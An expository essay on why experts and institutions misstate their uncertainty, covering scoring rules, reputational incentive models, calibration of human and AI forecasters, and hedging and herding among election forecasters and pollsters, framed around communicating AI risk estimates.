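# Why experts and institutions overstate their uncertainty, and what this means for communicating AI risk

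## What does it mean to overstate uncertainty, and how can it be detected?

Governments, investors and the public ask experts how likely it is that a storm will reach the coast, a candidate will win, or a new technology will do great harm. The answer depends on what the expert believes and on how the expert chooses to express it. A bold forecast that fails may damage the expert's reputation more than a cautious one. Meteorologists were already writing about this problem in 1950.

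AI has made it more important to know whether experts overstate their uncertainty. Researchers and company heads publicly estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, often called p(doom). Their estimates differ enormously, and nobody can wait for the outcome to see who was right. If they routinely sound less worried than they are, the warning the public hears is too weak. If they don't, it is a mistake to read extra alarm into their careful language. Overconfidence is also common among experts, and much cautious wording is sincere, so claims that an expert is overstating uncertainty need to be tested case by case.

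### Belief and report

In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between a forecaster's judgement and the forecast they issue, quality is the match between forecasts and what then happens, and value is the benefit to people who act on the forecasts. A forecaster who honestly reports a mistaken judgement is consistent, even though the forecast is wrong.

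*Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) uses "hedging" for any difference between the probability a forecaster states and the one the forecaster believes, in either direction. In everyday use, hedging means stating a claim more weakly than the speaker believes it, and this narrower sense fits the debate about AI better. Strategic hedging is done to protect the speaker's standing or freedom of action, not to inform the listener.

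Overstating uncertainty takes several forms. Suppose a volcanologist privately puts the chance of an eruption this month at 90%. She can move the number toward the middle and say 70%. Asked how much land the lava would cover, she can widen the range, saying 1 to 50 square kilometres when she expects 10 to 15. She can use vague words ("an eruption is possible"), or say "we cannot rule out an eruption", which is true whether the chance is 2% or 98%. She can move her estimate toward the consensus, reporting 75% because her colleagues think 60%, or she can decline the interview.

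Forecasters can also understate their uncertainty. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes Murphy calling the omission of uncertainty from forecasts "an extreme form of inconsistency". A forecaster who thinks rain is 80% likely but simply announces rain has misreported a belief, just as the volcanologist has.

For an event that either happens or does not, 50% is the most uncertain answer anyone can give. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is as likely as not but says 15% has hedged by understating the risk. They have not overstated uncertainty in the strict sense, because 15% expresses more certainty than 50% that things will turn out all right. (The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has given two such numbers, a higher one of his own and a lower one that allows for colleagues' opinions.) Someone who believes 2% and says 20% does overstate uncertainty, and makes the danger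 sound ten times larger. The same wish to stay out of trouble could produce either statement, but one makes the risk sound smaller and the other makes it sound larger, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

### Likelihood and confidence

This distinction often gets confused with a second one, between likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence, in the technical sense, is how good the evidence for that probability is. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can put the probability of heads at 50% with high confidence. If asked whether a government they have never heard of will fall this year, they might also say 50%, and mean only that they have no idea.

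The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has written rules to keep confidence separate from likelihood. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out five grades of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. These grades should not be read as probabilities. Likelihood has its own terms, including "very likely" (90 to 100%), "likely" (66 to 100%), "about as likely as not" (33 to 66%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1%). Report authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. *ICD 203*, a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, similarly requires intelligence analysts to choose likelihood terms from fixed sets and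 deals with confidence separately.

Rules like these still leave room for hedging. "Likely" is a correct label for anything from 66% upward, so a panel that believes 97% can write "likely" and follow the scale while telling the reader much less than it could. Readers may also misjudge the terms. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* points to research in which people who read them without the numbers attached interpreted them as a wide range of probabilities. *Confident, likely, or both?*, by a critic of the IPCC's system, notes a complaint that the distinctions between the system's scales remain unclear.

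This confusion can mislead people about AI risk. The statement "We have low confidence in any estimate of this risk" describes the evidence, but a listener can easily hear it as "the risk is low", which does not follow.

### Calibration

Judging the quality of a person's forecasts requires looking at many of them together. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. Underconfidence means giving probabilities too close to 50%, or ranges that are too wide, compared with actual outcomes, while overconfidence means giving probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, or ranges that are too narrow.

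The same forecasters can understate their uncertainty in some forecasts and overstate it in others. In an early check of this kind, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau sorted 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, 1950). When the forecast was 80% or more, it rained only half the time, so the forecasters were overconfident. When the forecast was between 20% and 39%, it rained one time in ten, so the stated probabilities were too close to 50% and overstated the uncertainty. The forecasters overestimated the chance of rain across the whole scale.

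One current method separates a lean toward yes or no from over- or underconfidence by fitting a straight line from stated log-odds to observed log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it does not. The line's height measures the lean, and its slope measures confidence. A slope of 1 is right, a slope below 1 means the statements were too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they were too timid. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies this method to people judging whether an image shows a blast, a type of immature blood cell. One group was badly overconfident, with an initial slope of roughly 0.29. At that slope, with no lean either way, events given a 90% chance happen about 65% of the time. The group's slope rose to 0.55 after work with an AI assistant, which only partly corrected the overconfidence.

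### Why honesty pays when only accuracy counts

Brier's larger purpose was to stop forecasters from gaming their assessments. He worried that a forecaster might let the scoring system do the forecasting by "hedging" or "playing the system", since working out what scores well can be easier than working out the weather. His remedy was the Brier score. In today's form it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not, averaged over all forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and saying 50% every time earns 0.25. (Brier's own version counted both the "rain" and the "no rain" column, so his figures run from 0 to 2, and one halves them to compare.)

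Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 90% likely. If she says 90%, she has a 90% chance of losing 0.1 squared, or 0.01, and a 10% chance of losing 0.9 squared, or 0.81, so her expected loss is 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09. If she hedges and says 70%, she loses 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it does not, so her expected loss is 0.081 + 0.049 = 0.13. Saying 100% is also worse than saying 90%, with an expected loss of 0.10.

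If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, her expected loss is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term comes from her real uncertainty, and she can't change it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when she reports what she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Reporting 70% when she believes 90% adds 0.04 to her expected loss, which is large by the standards of the field. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported a gap of 0.017 between the best models and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a benchmark where language models and people forecast real events.

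Not every reasonable-looking score works this way. Jolliffe and Stephenson also examine the linear score, which uses the difference between forecast and outcome without squaring it. Under that rule our forecaster expects to lose 0.18 by saying 90% and only 0.10 by saying 100%, so she does better by feigning certainty. Assessors can therefore encourage overconfidence as well as caution, depending on what they reward. Outside tournaments, most experts answer to employers, colleagues and newspapers, who do not judge them by Brier scores.

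### Three tests and their weaknesses

Nobody can observe a belief directly, so anyone who suspects strategic hedging has to infer it.

The most obvious way to detect overstated uncertainty is to compare statements with outcomes. If the things an expert calls 70% likely keep happening 90% of the time, the expert is underconfident. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* sets out a version of this check that uses a proper score, comparing what a forecaster gets with what her own forecasts imply. Someone who says 70% is in effect predicting an average loss of 0.21. If the events happen 90% of the time, she will lose only 0.13, a better result than her forecasts implied, which shows she is underconfident. An overconfident forecaster does worse than her forecasts imply.

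Detecting overstated uncertainty takes a long record of forecasts. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* looks at 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Its simulation showed that even perfectly calibrated forecasts would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time by luck alone. Extinction estimates have no record at all. Calibration checks can also miss overstated uncertainty. In Brier's illustration, it rained on three days out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every morning would look perfectly calibrated, even if she knew which three days would be wet.

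Comparing private and public statements is a more direct way to detect hedging, because private statements are closer to what people believe. They can be found in letters, minutes and leaked messages. They can also be collected through a procedure that Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend to climate authors, in which each team member writes down an individual assessment before the group discusses it. (The procedure was meant to prevent overconfidence, since groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it.) But private remarks don't always reflect belief. People exaggerate to friends and complain to colleagues, and leakers choose which messages to release. People may also change their minds between the two statements. An author who writes 90% alone and agrees to 75% after the meeting may have given in to the group or heard a good argument.

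The remaining method is to change the conditions under which experts answer and see whether their answers change. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting experts' probability judgements, often keeps answers anonymous. A researcher can ask the same question with and without anonymity, or pay some respondents for accuracy. If the answers shift when only anonymity has changed, concern for reputation is a good explanation. It is less clear which answer is the honest one, because anonymity lets people be careless or dramatic as well as candid. Payment also distorts answers if the scoring rule is a bad one, as the linear score shows. The method works much better on individuals than on institutions, since a central bank, for example, cannot set interest rates anonymously.

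### Underconfidence without a reputation

Even a long, clean record of underconfidence is not by itself evidence of a forecaster's motive. Some AI forecasting systems, for example, are underconfident even though they have no careers to protect.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several language models search the news, estimate the probability of an event and pass their answers to a supervising model. The models' estimates tend to be too close to 50%, so an event that deserves 85% may get 60%. To correct this, the researchers raised the odds to a fixed power, about 1.73, which turns a stated 60% into 67% and a stated 70% into 81%. On 498 questions this lowered the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. The same correction improved the median forecasts of human superforecasters, with a best power of 1.72. The median can fall short of what the pooled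 evidence supports even if no superforecaster is holding back, because each may know a different part of the evidence and move away from 50% only as far as that part warrants.

It is less clear why the models overstate their uncertainty. Alur and colleagues think the likely source is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that adjusts a model toward answers people rate highly. If they are right, incentives played some part, because something in the training favoured caution, but this is very different from an expert protecting their reputation.

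One example looks very much like hedging. OpenAI's model o3 was asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. It estimated that the record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any random week, then cut its answer from 98% to 97% "to hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". The record stood. But o3 also noted in its reasoning that the Paris pool was opening that week and that records tend to fall at major meets, which is a good reason for a slightly lower number. Even with the reasoning available, it is hard to tell how much of the reduction was judgement and how much was padding.

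Language models can be overconfident or underconfident. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), five leading models were all overconfident on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open mathematical conjectures at 62% on average, but settled nine. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than it would have got by answering 50% every time. The wording of the prompt can also affect confidence, even when no one's reputation is any more at stake. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), models were generally overconfident, but when the prompt cast the task as a narrative, two Claude models gave 50% probabilities to events that happened 80% of the time.

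Forecasters may also avoid extreme probabilities to allow for their own mistakes. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of forecasting tournaments on Metaculus, reports that 47% of the fifteen best prize-winning bots capped their most extreme predictions, against 29% of the lower half of winners. According to the review, this is because a single misreading or stale news item at very high confidence can erase a season's gains. A builder who caps a bot at 97% is allowing for the chance that it has misunderstood the question. An expert who will not go above 95% may be making the same allowance for her own errors, in which case 95% is what she believes.

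## Why would it pay an expert to sound less sure?

Allowing for one's own mistakes is part of forming an honest belief, but an expert may also soften a number to protect herself in case it turns out wrong. People remember an economist who dismissed talk of a recession a month before one began far more than they remember those who did so in years when no recession came. If a bold forecast that fails hurts a forecaster more than one that succeeds helps her, it is in her interest to report less confidence than she has, and simple algebra shows how much less.

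### Unequal costs

Here is a made-up example. A football pundit believes that the favourite has a 90% chance of winning a cup final. His audience marks him by the Brier score, with one change. If the favourite loses, his penalty is *k* times the usual one, because the clip of his prediction goes round the internet for a week. If he believes *p* and reports *r*, his expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + *k*(1 − *p*)*r*²

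and it is smallest when

*r* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*k*).

With *k* = 1 he should say 90%. With *k* = 3 his best report is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, and with *k* = 9 it is 50%. He is dividing the odds he believes by *k*, so nine to one becomes three to one when *k* = 3 and even when *k* = 9. If *k* were 19, his best report would be only 32%, although he believes the favourite has a 90% chance of winning. Hedging also reduces his expected penalty by much more as *k* grows, from 0.252 to 0.225 at *k* = 3 and from 0.738 to 0.45 at *k* = 9.

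The same arithmetic can make an expert sound more alarmed than she is. Suppose a river forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of a flood. If the penalty for playing down a flood that happens is nine times the usual one, she does best to say 50%. If the town instead punishes false alarms three times as heavily as usual, because evacuations are expensive, she does best to say a little under 4%. Someone giving an extinction estimate could face either kind of audience.

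*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that if an audience multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the forecaster does best to multiply each outcome's probability by that outcome's weight, then rescale so the probabilities add up to 100%. In the extreme case, the audience looks back at forecasts only after a disaster, so the forecaster who predicts disaster every year gets the best score.

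The argument so far takes the size of the penalty as given. Economists have tried to explain where the penalty comes from by modelling an audience that uses each forecast to judge the forecaster's ability.

### Copying others to look able

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, asked why managers imitate one another's investments even when they have good private reasons not to. In their model, one manager, Anna, decides whether to invest, and a second, Ben, sees her choice before making his own. Each has private information that is either encouraging or discouraging. An able manager's information helps predict whether the investment will be profitable, while a poor manager's is noise, and neither Anna nor Ben knows which kind of manager they are. Employers see both choices and how the investment turns out, then revise their opinion of each manager. The managers care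 only about this opinion.

Suppose Anna invests and Ben's information is discouraging. Scharfstein and Stein assumed that able managers tend to make the same mistakes, because they respond to the same real evidence, while poor managers err at random. If Anna and Ben disagree, then, it reflects badly on both. If Ben follows Anna and the investment fails, they have at least made the same mistake, as able managers sometimes do. So Ben ignores his own information and invests.

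Ten years later Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that Ben would usually copy Anna even without shared mistakes. Suppose the public gives the investment a 55% chance of success, and each manager's information is right 70% of the time. Anna's encouraging information and Ben's discouraging information cancel out, which leaves the chance at 55%. Investing is still more likely to look right, so Ben invests. If a success would earn 10 million and a failure would lose 20 million, his employer loses 3.5 million on average, but the market rewards Ben for calling the outcome correctly and he has no stake in the profit. Scharfstein and Stein needed shared mistakes only because they had chosen a starting point at which Ben would otherwise be exactly indifferent.

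People also copy each other for reasons other than reputation. Anna's decision is evidence, and Ben might sensibly give it weight even if he were investing his own money in secret. In a long queue of investors, the decisions already made eventually outweigh anything one newcomer knows, and everyone after that follows the crowd. So agreement among experts does not by itself show that they are afraid to dissent.

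### Why an honest forecast can look bad

In *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen removed the other manager and studied a single expert. "Cheap talk" is economists' name for statements that cost nothing to make. The expert has some private information and makes a statement, and her audience later judges how good her information was by comparing the statement with what happened. She wants only to look well informed, and under almost any assumptions about her information, honesty is not the best way to do that.

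An expert who wants to look well informed has a reason to shade her forecast toward the consensus, because a striking forecast is more likely to look like the product of bad information. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and an economist's own analysis points to 4%. She thinks the public view and her analysis are equally reliable, so her honest forecast is 3%. Her audience knows that forecasters blend public and private information, so it can work back from the 3% to the 4% in her analysis. Since she expects growth of 3%, she expects the audience to conclude that her analysis was a point too high. She would look better if people thought her analysis had pointed to 3%. An honest economist with that analysis would forecast 2.5%, so she announces 2.5%. The figures are invented to illustrate the reasoning in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and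 Sørensen, 2011).

This only works while the audience expects honesty. Once people expect shading, they will take 2.5% as a sign that her analysis gave 4%, and she will have to go lower still. She therefore can't credibly report an exact number, but she can make a rough statement. *Professional advice* (2006), by the same two economists, shows that in one version of the model the expert can convey at most two messages, in effect "higher than you think" and "lower than you think". These give the direction of her private information but not its strength. If the public is already close to certain, she can't convey even the direction, because she would always do best to agree with the public. When experts speak one after another, the later ones eventually add no information, and public opinion settles before it reflects all the evidence.

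The form of hedging therefore depends on the audience. When people take forecasts at face value, experts shift them toward the consensus. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) describes the forecasts given to an audience that understands the expert's incentives as imprecise but not shifted in this way. That audience is not misled, but it learns less than the expert knows.

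Public opinion can also make an expert sound too sure. Suppose the public gives an event an 80% chance, and an expert whose information is right 70% of the time learns something that points the other way. Combining the two, she should put the chance at about 63%. If her audience wants a yes or no, "yes" is still more likely to be right, so she says yes and keeps the contrary evidence to herself. In the two-answer version of the model, she is honest only while the public's probability is between 30% and 70%. Outside that range she agrees with the public whatever she has found, and people who hear her become more confident than her evidence justifies.

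Experts who know how good they are may behave differently. Able experts have better information, so they tend to hold more extreme beliefs. This gives anyone who wants to look able a reason to exaggerate. Ottaviani and Sørensen found this effect when the audience expects an expert to state her overall belief. When the audience expects her to report only her own finding, she still leans toward caution, but less so the more able she is.

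### When boldness pays

In 1997 the economist Dean Croushore suggested that some people who answer forecasting surveys move their forecasts toward the consensus to avoid bad publicity, while others make unusually bold forecasts to stand out. The difference may depend on how the audience rewards forecasters. Newspapers rank economic forecasters, and coming first brings far more attention than coming second.

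The economist described earlier sees a public forecast of 2%, while her own analysis gives 4%. In a contest where the winners share one prize, her honest forecast of 3% gives her the best chance of being exactly right. Moving a little higher hardly reduces this chance, because the probability curve is almost flat at its peak, but it noticeably reduces the number of rivals she would share the prize with, because most of them are nearer 2%. So she puts more weight on her own analysis than it deserves. In the model of Marinovic and colleagues, if the typical error of both sources is one percentage point, she announces about 3.2%.

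They also combined the contest with the wish to look well informed. If reputation has a fifth of the weight in this example and the contest four-fifths, the two incentives cancel out and she reports exactly 3%. If reputation has a third of the weight, she says about 2.7%. As its weight approaches a half, her forecast falls back to the public's 2% and no longer reflects her analysis. In this model, she forecasts honestly only when the two incentives happen to balance.

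Sounding sure also pays when customers choose an expert before anyone can check the answer. A mechanic who names the fault at once gets the job and earns something even if he is wrong, while one who admits that the noise could have several causes may lose the customer. Statisticians who write about forecasting call this the mechanic's incentive. It should be strongest where customers cannot judge the work themselves and rarely come back. It reverses the pundit's problem, because here the expert is penalized for expressing doubt.

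### Motives other than reputation

Even people who do not care how clever they look may hedge to avoid blame. A doctor who tells a patient that a lump is "almost certainly harmless" will have to answer for it if she is wrong, however good her reasoning was. Saying "probably harmless, but come back in a month" protects her, and may also be better advice. Blame, unlike reputation, depends more on harm than on error. An official who wrongly predicts a flood looks foolish, but one who fails to predict a flood may face an inquiry. People who want to avoid blame will therefore often warn too much.

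Organisations also want to stay free to change course. A minister who says that a ban is "one option" can introduce it or drop it without breaking her word. She may not be hiding a belief, because the ban is her own future decision and she may not have made it yet. Her vagueness is strategic hedging only if she has already decided and speaks as if she hasn't.

Lawsuits give companies another reason to sound less sure. If a company writes "our product probably causes this injury", anyone who sues it can use that as evidence, so its lawyers will prefer "no causal link has been established". But the same lawyers will want a long list of remote hazards in the warnings to users, who might otherwise complain that nobody warned them. Fear of a lawsuit can therefore make a company understate a risk in one document and overstate it in another.

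Committees can understate what their members believe even when every member is candid. Suppose four of five panel members put the probability of some harm at 95% and the fifth puts it at 70%. If the panel publishes only what everyone accepts, it can say "at least 70%". All five members believe this, but readers learn much less from it than they would from the five numbers. If the panel instead had to agree on an upper limit for the probability, the most worried member would set it.

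People may shift their answers toward the middle even when they have no audience to impress. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a respected way of paying people for honest probabilities, which rewards them with chances of winning a prize. In theory, honest answers give participants the best chance of winning. But when the researchers told participants how the payments worked, more of them misreported their beliefs, and their answers moved toward the middle. An experiment that pays experts for accuracy and finds cautious answers may therefore have caused some of that caution.

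### Why listeners cannot simply undo the hedge

If listeners knew that the football pundit's penalty for missing an upset was three times the usual one, they would hear 75%, multiply the odds by three and recover the 90% he believes. In practice they don't know how much he fears an upset, so they can't tell whether 75% comes from a frightened pundit who believes 90% or a candid one who believes 75%. If they correct both, they will misread the candid one.

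A listener who does know the speaker's motives faces another difficulty, because the speaker can anticipate how the listener will correct for them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this problem for a speaker who knows something the listener does not and whose interests differ from the listener's. In another made-up example, an engineer knows how severe the coming winter floods will be on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The mayor wants to spend an amount that matches the severity, but the engineer always wants her to spend 10 more.

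If the mayor took the engineer's number at face value, he would add 10. If she subtracted 10, he would add 20. No precise figure can be trusted. But suppose he says only whether the severity is below or above 30. The mayor spends the middle of the range, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". When the true severity is exactly 30, the engineer would like her to spend 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he does not mind which she chooses. At any lower severity he prefers 15, and at any higher one he prefers 65. He therefore has no reason to lie, and the vague statement is believable where an exact one would not be. Crawford and Sobel proved that communication in such settings always takes this form, with the speaker in effect revealing only which interval the truth lies in. (In a 2021 correction, Kono and Kandori found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, repaired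 it and confirmed the theorem.)

The closer the two sides' interests, the finer the intervals can be. With a gap of 2 instead of 10, the engineer could use up to five grades of severity. Vagueness can therefore be reasonable, because demanding an exact number from an expert with a stake in the decision may only produce a number that nobody should believe. The engineer's conflict with his audience exists before he speaks, but for an expert who cares about her reputation, being judged creates the conflict. She wants to use everything the public already knows, while her audience wants to set that aside to see what she contributed.

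Listeners seem to judge experts less well than the theory assumes. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023), in *Looking into crystal balls*, ran the reputational game in a laboratory. One participant reported on private information, and another, who saw the report and the outcome, judged how good that information was. Participants misreported often, even in conditions where honesty could have been an equilibrium. The judges struggled to learn the reporters' strategies. They also gave accuracy more weight when reporters were more likely to misreport. The theory recommends the opposite, because a reporter who merely repeats what everyone expects will often be accurate. If audiences outside the laboratory behave the same way, they will leave much hedging uncorrected and sometimes reward it.

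### What the real cases should show

These theories can predict opposite behavior from experts who seem similar. An expert has reason to hedge when the audience knows her name, remembers failures longer than successes, and has a clear consensus to compare her with. She has reason to overstate her confidence when the audience rewards the single best forecast, or hires her before it can check her work. A newcomer could do either, because she may want to stand out but also has more to lose from one bad mistake. Marinovic and colleagues cite studies in which less experienced security analysts stayed closer to the consensus, while other studies they review found that analysts as a group exaggerated their private information.

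Honesty should be more common where the public is unsure, as Meloso and colleagues found in the laboratory. Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable* quotes Ottaviani advising firms to trust experts more when the outcome is more uncertain. His co-author Nunnari adds that experts have a strong reason to be truthful when their reputation depends heavily on whether their statements prove accurate. Forecasters in scored tournaments should therefore hedge less than commentators whom nobody scores. Extinction estimates come close to the opposite extreme, where nobody will ever see the answer. In the model of Marinovic and colleagues, a forecaster in that position who cared only about looking well informed would always repeat the public view.

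Researchers can also distinguish the motives by comparing signed with anonymous forecasts. Experts' anonymous forecasts should be further from the consensus than their signed ones if they fear embarrassment, and closer to it if they are competing for attention.

Errors can separate the theories if they are sorted by whether the forecast was above or below the consensus. If forecasters shade toward the consensus, outcomes should on average be higher than the above-consensus forecasts. If forecasters exaggerate, outcomes should on average be lower than those forecasts, closer to the consensus. Sorting errors by outcome instead can make honest forecasters look timid. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that even honest forecasts understate booms and slumps, because nobody has enough information to predict the extremes in full.

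Institutions will probably be vaguest about their own future decisions and more precise about events they do not control. If the need to agree weakens a committee's statements, its published wording should be softer than its members' average private view, and softer still where every member has a veto.

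## Do election forecasters and pollsters hedge?

Election forecasters work under most of the conditions that we'd expect to make an expert hedge. They publish under their own names, people remember when they get an election wrong, and people can compare their forecasts with the consensus in the polls. But they also compete for readers, and readers notice forecasters who stand out.

*Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) identifies reasons for forecasters to sound less sure than they are, and reasons to sound more sure. Andrew Gelman, a statistician, and his co-author G. Elliott Morris, a data journalist, were running *The Economist*'s forecast of the 2020 presidential election at the time.

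### Pressures in both directions

The main reason to expect forecasters and pollsters to be cautious is that a bold failure hurts them more than a bold success helps them. Suppose a forecaster publishes ranges that should contain the result half the time. Readers will count each range as a hit or a miss. If she widens the ranges until they contain the result 70% of the time, she gets more hits, and the ranges still look narrow enough to be useful.

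One of the four had already stopped forecasting elections for a related reason. In 1992 this author built a model that forecast the presidential election from economic and political data, without polls, and published its probabilities for fun. The author did not repeat the exercise at later elections, partly because "one bad-luck election could make us look like fools". Checks of published forecasts cannot detect this kind of hedging, because the forecaster publishes nothing. The four add that forecasting felt safer later, when there were more forecasters and each was less exposed. They had also heard of news editors who did not want to "call the race" before election day, whatever their model showed, but this is hearsay about unnamed people and so is weaker evidence than the author's own admission.

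Forecasters also face pressure to be bold. Most readers want to know who will win, so a wide range can feel like a refusal to answer, and a forecaster may narrow her range to stand out from rivals.

Shortly before the 2016 election, Sam Wang, a neuroscientist who forecast elections, gave Hillary Clinton a 98% chance of winning. Scott Adams, the cartoonist, gave Donald Trump a 98% chance of winning in a landslide. Trump won, but with a minority of the votes. Wang then explained the polls in the *New York Times*, and Adams announced that his Twitter following had reached 100,000. Allan Lichtman, a historian who predicts the winner from a checklist of thirteen "keys", still got a respectful hearing every four years.

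These three cases can't show that boldness is safe, because forecasters who made bold predictions, failed and then disappeared would not be on the list. Gelman himself later judged, in *The election is coming* (2024), that Wang's and Adams's statements won attention but ultimately hurt their standing as forecasters. He also wrote that a bad miss would hurt him more than doing better than other forecasters would help him, so he helped *The Economist* without making forecasting a large part of his work.

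Wang's 98% was also a mistake about polls, because his model did not allow for state polls all being wrong in the same direction, as they had been before. Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, favoured Clinton too but left much more room for a polling error, and journalists respected him for it afterwards. Gelman describes this as a way to stay safe, by shading toward 50/50 to cover unforeseen events, but Silver's forecast was also the better reading of the evidence.

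### FiveThirtyEight's record

In 2020 Silver wrote that it was appropriate to make "fairly conservative choices", especially about unlikely outcomes, and that this had given FiveThirtyEight a well-calibrated record in which "our 20%s really mean 20%". Gelman and colleagues replied that deliberately conservative forecasts can be expected to be underconfident, and that the site's own calibration chart suggested they were. Political events that FiveThirtyEight had put at 20% happened about 14% of the time, and events it had put at 80% happened about 88%. That is a slope of roughly 1.4 on the log-odds scale, where a slope above 1 indicates underconfidence.

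FiveThirtyEight's sports forecasts, by contrast, seemed well calibrated. Gelman and colleagues suggest that a forecaster's reputation is less at risk in sport, where bettors are used to odds. Another explanation is that forecasters can tune a sports model on thousands of games, but elections happen only every two years.

That shortage also limits what the chart can show. The chart drew on hundreds of thousands of forecasts, but these covered the same races day after day, in only a few election years. If favourites happened to do well in those years, the 80% forecasts would all look too low. Even ten independent events, each with a 70% forecast, would tell us little, because a well-calibrated forecaster could easily see anything from five to nine of them happen. Gelman and colleagues caution against making too much of the 14% and 88%, though they find the figures consistent with Silver's stated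 aim.

Nor does conservatism have to be strategic, since a forecaster may sincerely allow for what her model leaves out.

### How a small change in the vote forecast moves the odds

In September 2020 *The Economist* gave Joe Biden an 87% chance of winning, and FiveThirtyEight gave him 71%. Their forecasts of his share of the two-party vote were almost the same. *The Economist* put it at about 54%, with a standard error of 2 points, and FiveThirtyEight at roughly 53%, with a standard error of 3.

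Gelman and colleagues show how sensitive the odds are with a simplified calculation. They assume that Biden's share follows a normal distribution, and that he needed 51.7% to win because the electoral college favoured Trump. With a forecast of 54 ± 2, the winning line is 2.3 points below the forecast, or 1.15 standard errors, so

P(win) = Φ((54 − 51.7) / 2) = Φ(1.15) = 0.875,

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. If the standard error is 3 instead, the same 2.3 points are only 0.77 standard errors, and the probability falls to 0.778, which the paper prints as 0.77. The forecaster still expects Biden to win 54% of the vote, but a reader who sees only the odds will think the race is closer.

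The larger standard error explains only part of the gap between the two forecasts. If we keep the standard error at 2 and lower the expected share to 53%, the probability is 74%. If we also raise the standard error to 3, it is 67%, a little below the 71% that FiveThirtyEight's full model produced. A change of half a point in expected vote share moves the probability by about six percentage points. Gelman and colleagues saw no easy way to choose between 54 ± 2 and 53 ± 3, so a forecaster who wanted to look less sure could lower the probability by ten points without colleagues calling the choice unreasonable.

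An odd-looking range can also come from the way a model works. FiveThirtyEight's 95% range for Biden's share in Florida ran from 42% to 60%, although he was at 52% in the polls there. Gelman and colleagues suspected that the model let the states vary too independently. Independent errors cancel out when they are added up across the country, so a modeller who wants a sensible national range has to make each state's range too wide. *The Economist*'s model had the opposite problem, at one point giving Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote, which its makers thought was too high. They fixed bugs in the code and improved the model, and the figure dropped to 98%. In 2024 Gelman wrote that forecasters generally adjust a model when its prediction seems implausible, and that it would usually be a mistake not to. Pundits and betting markets influence what seems plausible, so these adjustments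 can also move a forecast toward the consensus.

### Do pollsters copy one another?

Forecasters depend on pollsters, who face the same temptation. A pollster whose result is far from everyone else's may move it toward the average before publishing, or not publish it at all. This is called herding, and statisticians look for it by checking whether polls differ less than random sampling would lead them to expect.

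Suppose a race is exactly tied and a pollster questions 800 voters at random. The lead in such polls will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so only about half of them should show a lead of 2.5 points or less. Silver applied this reasoning to the swing-state polls of October 2024. Hot Air (2024) quotes him as saying that, given their sample sizes, 55% of those polls should have shown a result within 2.5 points of a tie, but almost 80% did. If the polls were independent, the chance of so many close results would be 1 in 9.5 trillion.

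Silver had made the same accusation ten years earlier. In the 2014 Senate elections, polls leaned toward the Democrats in most competitive states, and in three states the polling average missed by more than 10 points. Bleeding Heartland's *IA-Sen polling seen as proof of "herding" by pollsters* (2014) describes the race in Iowa, where the final poll by Selzer & Co differed greatly from every other poll that week and was the only one close to the result. A pollster who moves an odd result toward the average will usually make her poll more accurate, because an average of many polls is more reliable than a single one. But if the early polls were wrong by chance, everyone who follows them will be wrong too. Still, people remember an outlier more easily when it turns out right. In 2024 Selzer's last Iowa poll put Kamala Harris three points ahead, and Trump won the state by thirteen.

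iMediaEthics' *Why the Midterm Election Polls Stunk* lists other explanations for the 2014 polling errors: a late surge to the Republicans, undecided voters who mostly chose them, and wrong guesses about who would vote. These could explain why the polls were wrong, but not why they agreed with one another.

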